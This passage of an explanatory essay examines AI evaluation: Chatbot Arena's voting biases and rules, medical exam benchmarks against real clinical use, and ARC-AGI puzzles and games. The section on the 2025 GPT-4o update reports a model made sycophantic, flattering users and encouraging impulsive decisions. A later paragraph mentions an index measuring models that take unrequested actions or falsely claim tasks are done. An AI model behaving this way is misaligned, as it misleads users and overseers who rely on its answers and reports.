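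Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

Li and colleagues warn that longer answers may also be better ones. When a model writes out the steps of a calculation, the answer becomes both longer and more likely to be correct, and the adjustment can't separate the appeal of length from the appeal of correctness. It may therefore penalise some answers for being thorough. It also omits other traits, such as confidence and flattery. Arena later made a similar adjustment for how positive an answer sounds, with the same warning. Randomised experiments, such as showing voters the same content at two lengths, would give better evidence.

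### Preference and usefulness

Even if nobody games the site, a vote records which answer someone preferred soon after reading it. People often ask about things they don't know, so they may not notice a mistake. The best answer to a question about a contract or a knee injury may only become clear weeks later.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform, reports good agreement between visitors' votes and experts' judgements. But experts can also prefer a polished answer to a correct one. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Overall, answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. So although agreement with experts shows that the votes aren't random, the winning answers may still be wrong.

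The mix of questions also limits what the ranking covers. Singh and colleagues note that Arena's users are disproportionately software developers, who like to ask puzzles and maths problems. A published sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. At the time, the site also cut off prompts at 12,000 characters, which ruled out work on long documents. Individual users also want different things, so the model that wins the most votes may not be the best one for a particular person.

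Recent rankings suggest that ordinary conversation no longer separates the best models well. In mid-November 2026, five of Anthropic's models, from Claude Opus 4.6 to the much newer Opus 5.5, were within six points of each other, as IT之家 reported. A six-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51%. Opus 4.8 was 27th, well below the older Opus 4.6. On the 100 hardest tasks in the coding benchmark FrontierCode, however, Opus 5.5 scored about 20 points more than Opus 4.8, though on a revised version of the benchmark. These models may all answer everyday questions about equally well, or voters may not be able to see the differences. Either way, similar Arena scores don't mean that the models have stopped improving at harder work.

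### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with its own users in 2025. On April 25 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The model was too quick to flatter and agree with people, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

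OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using ratings from several sources, including checks on whether an answer is correct and safe. For this update, OpenAI added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks that ChatGPT users give. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main source of ratings, which had been limiting flattery.

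The usual tests before release didn't reveal the problem. Scores on OpenAI's own evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users got the new model while the rest kept the old one, and those who tried the new one seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and released the update, and it now says that releasing it was the wrong decision.

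User approval misled OpenAI in this case even though the company wasn't trying to climb a leaderboard and the users were doing their own tasks in the actual product. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A person may give a thumbs-up when a chatbot praises a bad plan and regret it later, after the rating has entered the training data.

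The account is OpenAI's early assessment, and the company published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes. Within two days of the full release, user feedback, early usage and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that the model was not behaving as intended. This suggests that people can recognise flattery, but a count of which answers they liked may not record their complaints about it.

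### Rules and standing in late 2026

Arena has since changed several of its rules, including one that addresses what went wrong with Llama 4. By October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* required a company that wanted its model on the leaderboard before the public release to confirm in writing that the version tested was identical to the one it would release. If the two differed, Arena would remove the model until it could test it again.

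Arena now labels scores from private testing "preliminary" until the model has collected enough votes after its release. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena had promised this label only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel. It also publishes a list of the models it has retired from battles, another of the researchers' requests.

Companies may still test several private variants and withdraw one before its test is complete. Arena hasn't adopted Singh and colleagues' two main proposals, which were to publish every variant's score and to strictly limit how many variants a company can test, for example to three at a time. It also still shares conversations from private tests with the developers. The new rules should remove most of the benefit of a lucky score, but a company can still use private tests to learn what voters like and build its next model to suit them.

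Arena has also become a large business. Its annualized revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, which Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, attributes to a paid evaluation service. The company raised money in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). The service's customers include AI developers, so Arena has a financial reason to please companies whose models it ranks. However, it has published the code that computes its ratings and part of the data.

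On the day of the funding announcement, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, a ranking based on whether models take actions that nobody asked for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or claim to have finished a task when they haven't. Preference votes can miss false claims of success, because a user who believes one has no reason to vote against the model that made it. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models were near the top of the first list, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth.

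## Medical exam questions and medical advice

Medical licensing exams have an answer key, whereas Chatbot Arena relies on voters who often can't tell whether an answer is correct. Doctors also have to pass these exams before they can practise. Researchers therefore adopted them to measure whether language models could help with illness. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. About 60% tested models on public benchmarks made from medical exams, most often MedQA.

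*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, which was built from real and practice exams that anyone could read online. The English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), including 1,273 in the test set. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. One question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days and recently had unprotected sex. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture of it grows nothing. The correct option is the bacterium that causes chlamydia, and the others are the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and syphilis, and the disease lupus.

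The best system scored 36.7% in 2020. Language models have since come close to full marks on such exams. Four leading models of 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*.

Researchers have used these scores to support claims that models encode clinical knowledge or even reason like a physician. For example, *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* cites the passing score of Google's Med-PaLM on USMLE-style questions as a sign that such models could help with diagnosis. It adds that doctors also judge advice by whether the reasoning considered everything relevant about the patient, such as how long the symptoms have lasted, which a count of correct answers doesn't measure.

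### What an exam shows about a doctor

To become a doctor, a person has to pass written exams and also spend years learning to question patients, examine them and notice when something is wrong. In people, these skills tend to develop alongside medical knowledge, so a test of the knowledge also gives some evidence of the skills. Alaa and colleagues compare the USMLE to the SAT, which American colleges use as a rough guide to how applicants will do as students. Exam boards have refined such tests over decades by watching how people perform, and researchers have studied whether doctors' USMLE scores correlate with their later professional success. That is evidence of predictive validity, but only for people. A language model can learn what is in the textbooks without acquiring any of the other skills.

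Whoever writes a medical exam question has already done much of a doctor's work. The question may report the patient's recent holiday and the results of the right urine tests, while leaving out most of what doesn't matter. The answer options then narrow the possible diagnoses to four. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) argues that such questions can hide serious weaknesses in a model, such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering every test available.

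### Exam questions and hospital records

Alaa and colleagues argue that researchers should check a medical benchmark against clinical records before using it to compare models. They tried this with MedQA and the records of a large academic medical centre. The correct answer to each question was either a drug or a diagnosis. They paired each question with ten real cases in which the doctor's notes gave the same answer in the assessment and plan section. They then tested seven models on both the questions and the cases.

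For each model they calculated

$$\alpha = P(\text{correct on a real case} \mid \text{correct on the matching question}).$$

$\alpha$ ranged from 0.29 to 0.56, where 1 would mean that a correct exam answer guaranteed a correct decision in practice. It was only slightly higher than each model's overall accuracy on the real cases, and Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict success on similar cases.

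The comparison with overall accuracy makes the link look weaker than it is, because the overall figure includes the same successes. It is more informative to compare $\alpha$ with $\beta$, the accuracy on cases whose matching question the model got wrong. If $a$ is the model's MedQA accuracy and $r$ its accuracy on all the matched cases, then

$$r = a\,\alpha + (1-a)\,\beta .$$

For PMY MedLlama, $0.36 = 0.75 \times 0.45 + 0.25\,\beta$, so $\beta$ is about 0.09. The last column of the table gives $\beta$ for each model. Rounding in the published figures could change these values by a few percentage points.

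| Model | MedQA (%) | All real cases (%) | Cases whose question it got right (%) | Cases whose question it got wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | 18 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | 41 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | 19 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | 11 |

Four of the seven models were at least two and a half times as accurate on cases matching MedQA questions they had answered correctly as on cases matching questions they had missed. A model's MedQA answers are therefore some evidence of which topics it can handle.

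Exam scores are much less useful for choosing between models. Llama 3 came sixth on MedQA and first on the real cases, while GPT-4 came second on MedQA and sixth on the real cases. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the two sets of scores as modest, but across the seven models in their table it is about −0.06, which is practically zero. GPT-4 often gave no answer for the real notes, which may have lowered its score, but without it the correlation is still only about 0.2. Seven models are too few to rule out a stronger link, but ImageNet rankings stayed much more consistent when models were tested on other pictures from the web.

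Alaa and colleagues also used software to pick out the medical concepts in the questions and the notes. The notes contained many more, and a lot of them were irrelevant to the decision at hand. MedQA also has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment, compared with what doctors deal with in practice.

The experiment is a demonstration of a method, and it has weaknesses. It treats the doctor's decision as the right answer, although another drug might have been just as good. Two patients who take the same drug may also have little else in common, so a question and its ten cases may not test the same knowledge. Every model's MedQA score fell as the number of options rose, so some of the drop in scores from the questions to the notes comes from losing the list of options, though doctors don't get such a list either.

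### None of the other answers

The answer options may also allow shortcuts, because a model may recognise the usual answer to a familiar kind of question. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by replacing the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. In the chlamydia question, a system that can identify the cause should rule out lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis, and pick the new option.

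Six models answered both versions of the 68 questions, writing out their reasoning first. They scored between 81% and 96% on the originals, and all six did significantly worse on the altered questions. The two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, dropped least. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%.

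Bedi and colleagues take the drops as a sign that the models rely on familiar patterns more than on reasoning. They argue that the medical reasoning stays the same when the option changes, which isn't quite true. In the original question, a system only has to see that chlamydia fits best, but in the altered one it has to be confident enough to reject everything else on the list. Exam questions usually ask for the *most likely* cause, which also encourages a test-taker to choose the least bad option. No doctors took the altered test, so nobody knows how many points a person would lose.

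Greater difficulty probably can't explain the whole drop in accuracy, since models with nearly equal scores on the original questions differed widely on the altered ones. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini kept most of their accuracy, so not all language models have this weakness. The study has only 68 questions. It is also from early 2025, and later models may do better on this test. But *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) still describes models as strong on multiple-choice questions for medical specialists and weaker at complex medical reasoning.

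### Members of the public with a chatbot

Even if a model knows enough medicine, a patient has to benefit from that knowledge through a conversation. Andrew Bean, first author of *Measuring what Matters*, led a randomised study of such conversations with 1,298 people in the UK. The study appeared as a preprint, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

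Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each about a person who falls ill at home. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do from five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Bean's team randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, respectively. The fourth, a control group, could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website.

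The researchers first gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did worse. Participants in each of the three chatbot groups named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in at most 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition in 47.0% of cases, more than any chatbot group, and chose the right action about as often as the chatbot groups did.

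Information was lost in both directions between participants and the chatbot. Participants often left out details the chatbot needed. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. One participant, whose scenario was about gallstones, told the chatbot about severe stomach pains that seemed to follow takeaway meals but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, and the participant accepted that.

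Participants also failed to use good suggestions. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, about twice as often as participants gave one in their final answers. It usually named several possibilities, and people had no good way to tell which was right. So roughly half of the loss came before the model made its suggestions and half afterwards. The models could also be inconsistent: when two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

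Neither of the usual substitutes for such a trial would have predicted its result. The models' scores on related MedQA questions poorly predicted how well people did when using the models. Bean's team also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and their performance on a scenario only weakly predicted how people would do on it. Simulated patients probably write fuller descriptions than people do and read the whole reply.

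The participants were not ill and worked from written descriptions of symptoms. Someone with a real pain in the side knows where it hurts and has more reason to keep asking questions. The results could therefore understate how useful chatbots are to patients, although the control group worked under the same conditions.

The age of the models is a more serious limitation, because all three came out in 2024. A newer model that prompts users for missing details could recover much of what the participants left out, and one that gives a clear recommendation could reduce mistakes in acting on the answer. Later comparisons between AI and doctors don't settle whether this has happened. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency room cases, against 55% for physicians. *Towards autonomous medical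 artificial intelligence agents* compares an AI agent with ten physicians on hospital records. Neither comparison required an untrained person to describe the symptoms or act on the answer. Someone would have to repeat Bean's trial with today's chatbots to find out how they do.

### Diagnosis one question at a time

A doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and a benchmark can include these decisions without involving patients. *AgentClinic*, for example, turns MedQA questions into conversations. The model plays the doctor and has 20 turns to question a simulated patient and request measurements before it gives a diagnosis. *AgentClinic* reports scores of 62.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51.6% for GPT-4 and 19% for Llama 3 70B. Three physicians averaged 54%, but their scores varied too much for a useful comparison with the models.

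Microsoft built a harder test of this kind, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Nori and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The AI system or physician receives two or three sentences about the patient, such as that a man in Argentina has a fever and is short of oxygen.
2. They can ask questions or order tests. A language model called the Gatekeeper, which has the full case file, reveals only what they specifically ask for.
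3. If they order a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result. In early trials it answered "Not Available", which gave away that the test was a dead end.
4. When they commit to a diagnosis, another language model compares it with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the treatment would be largely the same.
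5. A third program adds up the estimated cost of the visits and tests.

Microsoft had physicians check the first two of these programs. The physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and found eight possible problems, none of which revealed the diagnosis. They also agreed well with the automatic judge on a sample of diagnoses, and when they disagreed, the judge had usually been too strict.

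The system that Microsoft tested, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for mistakes. In the 2025 preprint, the panel mostly saved money. OpenAI's o3 got 78.6% of the cases right at an estimated $7,850 per case without the panel, and 79.9% at $2,397 with it.

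*Science* published the study on October 22, 2026, with updated results. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal's cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

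These results show that the knowledge behind high exam scores isn't tied to multiple-choice questions. A system that could only recognise the right option would not know which questions to ask. The journal's cases are public, so models may have seen some of the answers in training. To guard against this, Nori and colleagues developed the system without using the 56 most recent cases, many of which were published after the models' training data ended. The results on the emergency cases also show that the system isn't only good at the rare puzzles that medical journals tend to print.

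The comparison is less fair to the physicians than it looks. They were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would usually send a patient with such a puzzling illness to specialists. Having references raised their score by 14 points, which shows how much the test depends on knowledge of rare diseases. A computer can store that knowledge more easily than a person can.

SDBench is closer to real care than MedQA is, but its Gatekeeper answers every clear question accurately, even one phrased in medical language. A real patient may misunderstand the question, forget a symptom or decide that it isn't worth mentioning. The benchmark therefore leaves out both parts of the loss in Bean's trial, because the Gatekeeper's answers are reliable and nobody has to understand the diagnosis or act on it.

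### AI advice in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of training and a one-year internship. In early 2025, it gave 57 of these clinicians, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics, a tool called AI Consult, based on GPT-4o. Another 49 worked without it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits to the two groups.

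The tool ran automatically whenever a clinician finished a part of the patient's electronic record, such as the diagnosis. GPT-4o checked what the clinician had written and returned a colour. Green meant it had found no problems, and yellow meant there was advice that the clinician could open or ignore. Red meant a possible danger, such as a prescription for an antibiotic that the patient didn't need. Clinicians had to read red warnings before continuing, but they still made every decision.

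To measure the effect, 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Like the maintainers who reviewed AI patches for METR, they judged real work rather than test answers. In the study's main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%). Korom and colleagues report that one treatment error was avoided for every 13.9 visits. Combined with the 12.7% reduction, this implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. The share with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%.

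The care was given to real patients, but the physicians reviewing it saw only the written record. AI Consult prompted clinicians to fill in missing details, so some of the improvement could be in the notes rather than the treatment. That would matter most for errors in taking the patient's history, which fell by 31.8%, and less for errors such as prescribing the wrong drug, which also became rarer. The reviewers also often disagreed about what counted as an error, with a kappa of only 0.22 to 0.29 between two physicians who read the same record.

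The evidence on patients' health is weaker. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients have no follow-up data. Most people with minor illnesses recover whatever the clinician does, so a trial would need many more patients, or sicker ones, to detect a benefit of this size. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. OpenAI paid for the study, and some of its employees helped with the analysis and co-authored the paper.

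In the first month, clinicians had the tool but little help in using it, and treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which is not statistically significant. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning still in place, about as many as among clinicians who never saw the warnings. Penda reviewed the warnings, found that most were sound, and concluded that clinicians were missing or ignoring them. It made the tool faster, appointed a colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red warning dropped to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew to 12.7%.

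The size of the change is uncertain because the two periods' confidence intervals overlap. But Penda used the same model throughout, so no exam score could have predicted a difference between the two months.

### The same model with different users

GPT-4o was also one of the three models in Bean's trial, where it gave members of the public no advantage over a search engine. The model's medical knowledge was the same in Oxford's scenarios as in Nairobi's clinics, so it can't explain why the results differ. The users and the design of the tool are more likely reasons. Penda's clinicians had examined the patient and recorded the findings in medical terms, so the model received the kind of information that Bean's participants left out. It also commented on a decision the clinicians had already made, and they had the training to judge whether the comment was right. A member of the public given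 three possible illnesses has to choose between them without that training.

The two studies also used different tasks and measured different outcomes, so we can't tell how much of the contrast each factor explains. Spotting a mistake in a colleague's notes, for example, may be easier than giving advice from scratch.

A MedQA score can therefore measure medical knowledge accurately and still be a poor guide to what happens when people use the system. This is a different problem from dataset-specific exploitation. Contamination and familiar answer patterns may inflate exam scores somewhat, but the models in Bean's trial could identify the conditions when they were given the whole scenario. The mistake was assuming that this knowledge would reach the person who needed it. Testing models on new exam questions would rely on the same assumption, however well the questions were protected from leaks.

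The highest-scoring model is also not always the best tool. Penda found that clinicians needed an answer within a few seconds, before they had told the patient what would happen next. So it preferred a fast model, even though slower reasoning models did better on difficult medical questions.

Microsoft's next study should test whether MAI-DxO can get information from patients who may be frightened, vague or mistaken about their symptoms, which is one of the things SDBench leaves out. EconoTimes reports that patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will talk to the system themselves, and that researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently.

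## ARC-AGI and learning new tasks

Training on textbooks can prepare a language model for a medical exam. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted a benchmark where that kind of preparation wouldn't help, and in 2019 he released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Its puzzles are made of coloured grids, and each has its own rule, which a system must work out from a few examples. The target problem is learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently, which is how Chollet defines intelligence.

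### Buying skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is evidence of intelligence only if we know how the system acquired it. Someone who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its developers can write their own knowledge into it or give it so much practice that it rarely meets an unfamiliar situation. For example, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

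Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills, over some range of tasks. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, one after an hour of play and the other after 1,000 hours. They would score the same on a test of skill, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

A test of this ability has to limit how much knowledge and practice can raise a score. The tasks must be new to the developers as well as to the system, because a developer who has seen a task can work out the solution and program it in. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests using a method its programmer had worked out.

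*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all that people mean by the word. The objection that no dataset can represent a general ability also applies to ARC, since every puzzle in the original version has the same format.

### One puzzle

Each puzzle has two to five demonstrations, according to *ARCLE* (2024). A demonstration is a pair of grids, one before and one after some change. The solver then receives a new grid and must draw how it looks after the same change.

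In a simple puzzle of this type, the first demonstration starts with a green square outline on a black background and ends with the inside of the square coloured yellow. The rule could be to fill the outline, or to paint a yellow block in the middle of the grid. The second demonstration has two green shapes near the edges, one closed and one with a gap. Only the closed one turns yellow inside, so the rule must be to fill areas that green encloses completely. The test grid has a tangle of green lines that enclose three small areas, and the solver has to colour only those three. Random guessing is very unlikely to work, because even a three-by-three grid has a billion possible colourings with ten colours.

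The puzzle requires only basic ideas such as "object" and "inside", with no language or facts about the world. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes how Chollet made 1,000 such puzzles by hand and kept some hidden for testing. As with Winograd schemas, the design was supposed to rule out shortcuts. Memorising the public puzzles wouldn't give a system the answers to the hidden ones, and a few demonstrations contain too little data for the statistical learning that works on large datasets.

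The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the benchmark and keeps two kinds of hidden test set. It uses the "semi-private" set to test companies' models over the internet, so there is a small risk that those tasks leak. It guards the fully private set more closely and uses it for contests.

### Program search and o3

The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the winner's method as brute-force search. The developers wrote a library of operations, such as rotating a grid or filling an enclosed area, and the program tried combinations until one reproduced every demonstration. With 100 operations there are a million sequences of three, which a computer can check quickly. The developers hadn't seen the hidden puzzles, but they knew the format and could supply the operations. So the developers'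 knowledge and a lot of computation could account for part of a system's score, even on a benchmark designed to prevent that.

Language models did much worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The best score among purpose-built systems rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest, according to ARC Prize (2024). Many of the gains came from test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters using a puzzle's demonstrations before answering.

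In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimates the cost at $26 per puzzle, compared with about $5 to pay a person. With 172 times as much computing power, o3 scored 87.5% at an estimated $4,560 per puzzle.

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped. ARC Prize also reports that a large combination of contest entries scored 81% on the private set, so systems built only for these puzzles could do about as well as o3. o3's result was remarkable because the same model could also write code and answer science questions.

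ARC Prize called o3's result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks but did not consider the model AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. ARC Prize predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the next version of the benchmark, and that a smart person would score over 95%.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It has the same format as the first version, but a puzzle may combine several rules, and people take about five minutes on each one instead of 30 seconds. Chollet and colleagues report in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. That score isn't directly comparable to the 75.7% on the first version, because the o3 that OpenAI had released by then was different from the one ARC Prize tested in December 2024.

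By December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025). In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

ARC Prize suspects that practice explains part of the rise on both versions. A company can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, a hidden test puzzle will probably resemble one the model has practised. As evidence, ARC Prize cites reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think that referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC uses those colours for 3 and 6, but the prompt gave the model only numbers and did not mention ARC.

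This shows that the model had seen ARC material, which has been online since 2019, but not how much the exposure raised its score. Simply reading about the puzzles doesn't seem to be enough to score well, because in March 2026 the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning first. Deliberate practice at reasoning through such puzzles could have had a larger effect.

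Contest results also show how well a specialised system can do. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the 2026 contest scored above 85% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% with a system that runs offline. Mithil Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports that it scored 44% on the public puzzles of the first version and 7% on those of the second. A system can therefore score high without having any other abilities, so to interpret Astra's 95.8%, we need to know what else Astra can learn.

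### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to discover which moves are possible, what the guards do and where to go. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

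The benchmark has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, and half of the hidden games are semi-private and half fully private. ARC Prize made the hidden games harder and deliberately different from the public ones, so that practising on the public games would help less. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one contest entrant found that results on the public games predicted the hidden score poorly.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize therefore says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not finish all of them. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

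The score depends on how many actions a player needs. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system for playing the games, gives the formula. If a human baseline needs $h_l$ actions on level $l$ and the AI system needs $a_l$, the system's efficiency on that level is $e_l = (h_l/a_l)^2$, capped at 1.15. Later levels count for more: in a game with $L$ levels, level $l$ has the weight $w_l = 2l/(L^2+L)$, and the weights add up to 1. A system that completes the first $k$ levels scores

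$$\min\Big(\sum_{l \le k} w_l,\; \sum_{l \le k} w_l\, e_l\Big).$$

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level. Suppose a system finishes the first three of five levels and takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each. Each completed level earns a quarter of its weight, so the game score is (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%. If the system had matched the baseline on those levels, it would have scored 40%.

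A low score can therefore reflect slowness as well as failure. But ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a model that finished every level just within that limit would still score about 4%. The best model at launch scored 0.5%, which is too low for slowness alone to explain, so models were failing to finish levels.

### What the harness adds

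ARC Prize's results on the semi-private games rose quickly, but they also came to depend on the harness:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness (%) | Provider's own features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
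| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2 | – |

The last three rows follow Faisal's account of ARC Prize's December results. Mowshowitz had given 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only the visible reply. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. A model could spend a long time working out what a key did and then lose the conclusion one move later, unless it had written it in its reply.

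OpenAI turned on two features it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. With both on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model was the same, so new training can't explain the gain.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same general setup for every company to keep comparisons fair. Since September it has published both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. They range from 96.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's features and from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness. On the standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), perhaps because it wrote more of its thinking in the visible reply when it had no private reasoning to use. In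 any case, the standard score partly measures how well a model takes notes.

The two Astra figures measure different things. The standard harness shows how models compare when they all have the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed under those conditions. The other figure shows how well the model plays when it can use the memory features its developer built for it. This second figure is more informative about whether the system people use can learn a new game. As in that setup, the human testers kept their memories between moves.

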